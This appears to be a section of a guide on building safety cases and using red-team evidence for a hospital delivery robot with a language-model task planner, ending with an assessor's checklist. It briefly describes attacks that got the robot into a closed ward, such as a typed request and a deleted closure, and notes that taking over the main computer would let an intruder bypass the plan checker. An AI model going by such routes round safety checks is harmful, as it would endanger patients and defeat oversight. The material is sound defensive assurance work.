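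In Stage 8, a claim based on testing needs evidence that the tests passed, that there were enough of them, that the testers worked in a trustworthy way, and that the test platform was sufficiently like the real system. The plan has to justify the coverage of requirements, surroundings, scenarios and rare cases. Red-team results can support such a claim, but "enough" is judged against the operating context from Stage 1, which does not include attackers. Without a description of them, nobody can say whether 50 attempts from a ward tablet were enough. The hospital should therefore add its attacker description to the context in Stage 1. Version 1.1, from July 2026, revised the verification stage but did not add attackers to the operating context.

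### What the Adelard templates add

The safety consultancy Adelard took a different approach in a set of templates for Dstl (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021). The templates use a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, which is similar to GSN. Whenever engineers break a claim into smaller ones, they also write a side claim that justifies the step. For example, if they divide "the robot is safe" into claims about its four requirements, the side claim is that meeting those four is enough to make the robot safe. The missing requirement about lifts would have made that side claim false.

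The templates cover requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a sensor based on machine learning, and later changes to the system. The requirements template divides its claim into three parts: the requirements are well defined, complete and valid. The monitor template combines up to three kinds of guard, which check the surroundings, the learned component's internal state, and its behaviour. The hospital's plan checker is a behaviour guard. The template also includes a claim about what the system does when a guard detects a problem.

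Engineers test a safety case mainly through defeaters, which are reasons to doubt its claims. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a recording of the robot in a closed ward. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt a claim without showing that it is false, such as the use of a simulator that leaves out reflections from steel doors. The engineers collect defeaters, partly by trying to build a case against their own claim. They attach each one to the claim it threatens, then answer it with new evidence, a change to the design or a narrower claim. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that this often reduces a doubt without removing it.

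Many of the defeaters in the templates came from two expert workshops in 2020. A red-team exercise can find and demonstrate others that workshop participants would not think of. It can also test assumptions about independence. In one calculation in the templates, five sensors that are each right 90% of the time give a correct majority verdict 99.1% of the time. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that this holds only if the sensors fail independently, so the 99.1% figure does not apply if an attacker can deceive three of them at once.

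The templates note that hostile people may be present where the vehicle operates, but they exclude the threat model (the description of possible attackers). They refer engineers to PAS 11281, a British code of practice, for the interaction between security and safety.

### Security-informed safety

Most safety arguments depend on things an intruder could change. A proof that the plan checker rejects every plan that enters a closed ward is useful only while the robot runs the program the engineers proved correct. In security-informed safety, the safety case must also include an argument that an intruder cannot change the conditions its claims depend on.

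To build this part of the case, engineers go through the diagram and write down the conditions under which each piece of support counts. They then identify which of the attackers described in the context could make those conditions false. The plan checker counts as support only if the program is the one they examined, the closure list matches what staff have closed, and every plan passes through the checker. Each condition becomes a claim that needs its own evidence, and penetration tests can supply much of it.

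The evidence also needs protection. Bloomfield and colleagues treat a report's trustworthiness as a separate claim from the one the report appears to support, and they list adequate security among the grounds for trusting it. If an intruder could edit the recordings of the hospital's 600 attempts, the count of breaches would be weak evidence.

Security and safety can also conflict. A serious software flaw may need a patch within days, but the patch can invalidate earlier test results, and the hospital's full test plan takes 40 working days. Waiting leaves the robot open to a known attack, while installing the patch at once means running a version that the safety case doesn't cover. The hospital should decide in advance which short set of tests is enough for an urgent patch, and restrict the robot's use until the remaining tests are complete.

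### The argument for SR1

SR1 forbids the robot from entering a closed zone. The first round of tests produced two findings against it. A typed request led the robot into ward 2's linen room (F-01), and the robot entered the ward in 45 of 50 attempts after someone deleted the closure (F-02).

Suppose the manufacturer and the hospital have repaired both. The map and the closure list now carry a digital signature, and only the infection-control team and the map manager hold the keys. The plan checker receives the list directly. If its copy is more than 30 seconds old, it treats every ward as closed. The testers have repeated their SR1 attacks on the new version. The top of the argument now looks like this:

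| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | The robot does not enter a zone that staff closed at least one minute earlier |
| Context: system and conditions | Robot software 3.3, plan checker rules 13, map 120, this hospital, wet or dry floors, quiet or crowded corridors |
| Context: attackers | A visitor who can use an unlocked tablet and move furniture, a temporary worker with a staff login, and a criminal on the hospital's network. None has a signing key or equipment for sending false lidar signals. |
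| Strategy | Follow a forbidden route from the task planner to the wheels, and show what stops it and what the barrier depends on |

The goal allows a minute because the checker's list may be up to 30 seconds old, and the robot then needs time to recheck its route and brake. At 1 m/s, it can travel 30 m while the list is out of date. SR1 allows no delay, so whoever closes a ward has to keep the robot out for the first minute. Nobody had noticed this gap until the engineers tried to write a goal they could support.

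| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Task planner: none of its plans can reach the motion planner without passing the plan checker | Design review; testers found no way round the checker in ten days of penetration testing |
| Plan checker: it rejects every route that crosses a zone on its list | Formal proof of its rules; it rejected all 300 forbidden routes that testers gave it directly |
| List and map: they match the staff's closures and the building | Comparison of every room with the floor plans; the robot refused unsigned changes; no breaches in 50 attempts with the closure deleted from the map server |
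| Position: the robot is where its software places it | No breaches in 50 attempts with moved trolleys, or in five replays on the real robot |
| Main computer: the attackers in the context cannot change its programs | Penetration test; the robot refused altered updates |
| Safety controller: staff can stop the robot within 1 second if they see it heading for a closed ward | Test results for SR3 |

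The argument doesn't depend on the language model producing safe plans. It holds however often the task planner proposes a route through ward 2, as long as the checker examines every plan. This also makes the model's undisclosed training data less important.

The safety controller contributes little to preventing entry because it has no map, so its sub-claim helps only when somebody is watching. It should support a separate claim about limiting harm after another barrier has failed, and should not be counted as a third barrier against entry just because it is the most dependable part of the robot.

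The engineers then attach the defeaters:

| Defeater | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The map showed ward 2's linen room as corridor (F-01) | Corrected map, check of every other room, retest with new requests | Answered |
| Someone deletes a closure (F-02) | Signed list that goes directly to the checker, retest | Answered for attackers without a key |
| Staff close a ward after the checker has approved the route | The checker examines the rest of the route whenever the list changes | Answered after the first minute |
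| An intruder blocks the wireless signal, so the list expires and the robot stops | SR1 still holds, but the robot might stop at a fire door | Moved to the argument for SR4 |
| An intruder takes over the main computer, on which the checker runs | The penetration test found no way in | Partly answered |
| False lidar signals shift the robot's estimated position | None, because nobody has tested this | Open, and excluded by the context |

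Takeover of the main computer is the most serious of these. An intruder who controlled it could bypass the checker and send commands to the wheels, which would make the proof of the checker's rules irrelevant. Ten days without a successful break-in is useful evidence, but a better-funded attacker could keep trying for months.

The sub-claim about position is also weak, because only 50 clean attempts and five replays support it. The hospital could strengthen it cheaply by placing a light folding barrier across the doorway of a closed ward. A lost robot would then detect the barrier as an obstacle, and its safety controller would stop it. But staff would have to remember to put the barrier in place, and it must not block an escape route.

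Excluding the false lidar signals from the context makes the argument valid but does not reduce the danger, so the safety officer still has to decide what to do about them. The officer can accept the risk in writing, pay for a test, or keep the robot away from wards with dangerous infections.

### The same argument written badly

A much shorter version of the argument might read:

| Element | Content |
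|---|---|
| Goal | The robot does not enter closed zones and is secure against attack |
| Solution | Report by an independent security company: "Red-teamed, no critical findings" |

The summary "no critical findings" could be true of a robot that drives into an infected ward. F-01 scored 4.0 under CVSS, which is a medium rating, and a flaw needs at least 9.0 to count as critical. A company that used CVSS could therefore find F-01 and still write that summary.

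The reader also can't tell whether anyone tried to get the robot into a closed ward. The testers may have spent their time trying to get patients' data while the robot's wheels were locked. Even if they did attack SR1, the fragment doesn't give their access level, the number of attempts, or the version of the robot. Any later update might have invalidated the result, and nobody could check.

The goal also joins two claims that need different evidence, and no argument between the goal and the report explains what keeps the robot out of the ward. If a defeater appears, such as a deleted closure, the engineers have nowhere in the argument to attach it. More test logs would not fix this. The hospital needs to name the barriers and say what each result shows about them.

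### What laws and standards require

Two EU laws matter most to a manufacturer that sells the robot in the European Union. The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is due to apply from 20 January 2027, after a correction moved the date from 14 January. It requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption. Where the risks make this appropriate, control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazardous situation. A forged stop command that leaves a robot in front of a fire door could therefore be a machinery law issue as well as a data security issue.

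The Cyber Resilience Act (2024/2847) applies to products with digital elements. Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. These include assessing cybersecurity risks, releasing products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and testing security regularly. The act exempts products covered by the EU's medical device rules, but a cabinet that only carries supplies is probably not a medical device.

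Neither law requires a red-team exercise or specifies a number of attempts. A hospital that wants 50 attempts per attack goal has to write that into its purchase contract.

Standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes them binding. Several are relevant to robots that plan, although most of them were written for other machines:

- ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots and includes cybersecurity where it affects safety. A hospital delivery robot is outside its scope.
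- UL 4600 concerns safety cases for autonomous products. Bloomfield and colleagues give it as an example of an approach that sets objectives without fixing how engineers must meet them. It suits the hospital's argument better than the others.
- ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity in road vehicles. It calls for an analysis of threats and a cybersecurity case, and penetration testing is one of the methods it mentions.
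- ISO/IEC 42119-7, on red-teaming AI systems, was still in draft in 2025. A supplier that cites it should state which version it used.

Some official documents have even less force than a voluntary standard. *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) relies on IEC TR 5469 for guidance on AI in safety functions, but notes that it is only a technical report. IEC TR 5469 supplements IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, which was written mainly for systems with predictable behaviour. The paper treats the resulting evidence about AI as one part of a safety case for the whole vessel.

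US defence policy comes closer to requiring adversarial tests, though only for weapons. The Defense Department's 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires testing to show that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems work as intended in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. The directive does not bind the maker of a delivery robot, but the hospital can still borrow the idea of an adaptive adversary, which is missing from SACE.

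### What regulators say they want

In September 2024, six British regulatory and assurance bodies discussed autonomous inspection robots at a workshop in Manchester run by CRADLE, a research partnership between the University of Manchester and the engineering company Amentum. The bodies cover workplace safety, nuclear power, rail, shipping, aviation and environmental protection. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) summarises the discussion by theme to keep the bodies anonymous, so readers can't tell which body held which view.

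The regulators' list of expected evidence doesn't name red-teaming, but several items would be hard to supply without adversarial tests. They want tests showing that the AI and the safety systems are independent. For the hospital, that means using the main computer to try to blind the safety controller. They also want cybersecurity measures during design and development, protection against foreseeable misuse by operators, and assurance that people can intervene when needed.

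They expect a safety case early in design that openly states its assumptions about the robot and its surroundings. Testing should combine simulation with physical trials and take place in restricted surroundings before wider use. The amount of evidence should match the complexity of the robot's tasks. This could justify a smaller test for a robot that carries linen along one corridor, but it gives no figure that a hospital could use to defend 50 attempts or 500.

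In a group discussion of railway robots, participants raised theft and trespassers as risks and noted that systems with human operators can often handle such outside factors better. The summary isn't official policy, and a regulator may ask for more in a particular case, but it can help a manufacturer decide what to prepare before the first meeting.

### An assessor's checklist

An assessor can use these questions to judge a red-team report that a manufacturer or hospital submits as evidence:

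1. Which safety requirement did each attack try to breach? If the report lists only software flaws, somebody still has to trace them to the robot's movements.
2. Are the robot, map and building the same as those in the safety case? If not, the report should explain why each result still applies.
3. What did the testers know, what could they touch, and which real attackers does that represent?
4. How many attempts and hours did each attack goal receive, and how many attempts succeeded? The failed attempts should be in the records as well.
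5. Who or what decided that a run was a breach? Measurements from outside the robot are better than its own logs.
6. Did the testers adapt their attacks after failures, or did they work through a fixed list?
7. Which barrier stopped each failed attack? If one barrier stopped nearly all of them, the assessor should ask what would disable it.
8. Which routes did nobody test, and does the safety case make claims about them anyway?
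9. Which findings remain open, and did someone other than the repairer retest the rest? A repair should also leave the robot able to do its ordinary work.
10. Could the testers report bad news freely, and did anything they found change the hazard list or the safety argument? If nothing changed after weeks of testing, the assessor should ask to see the raw findings.
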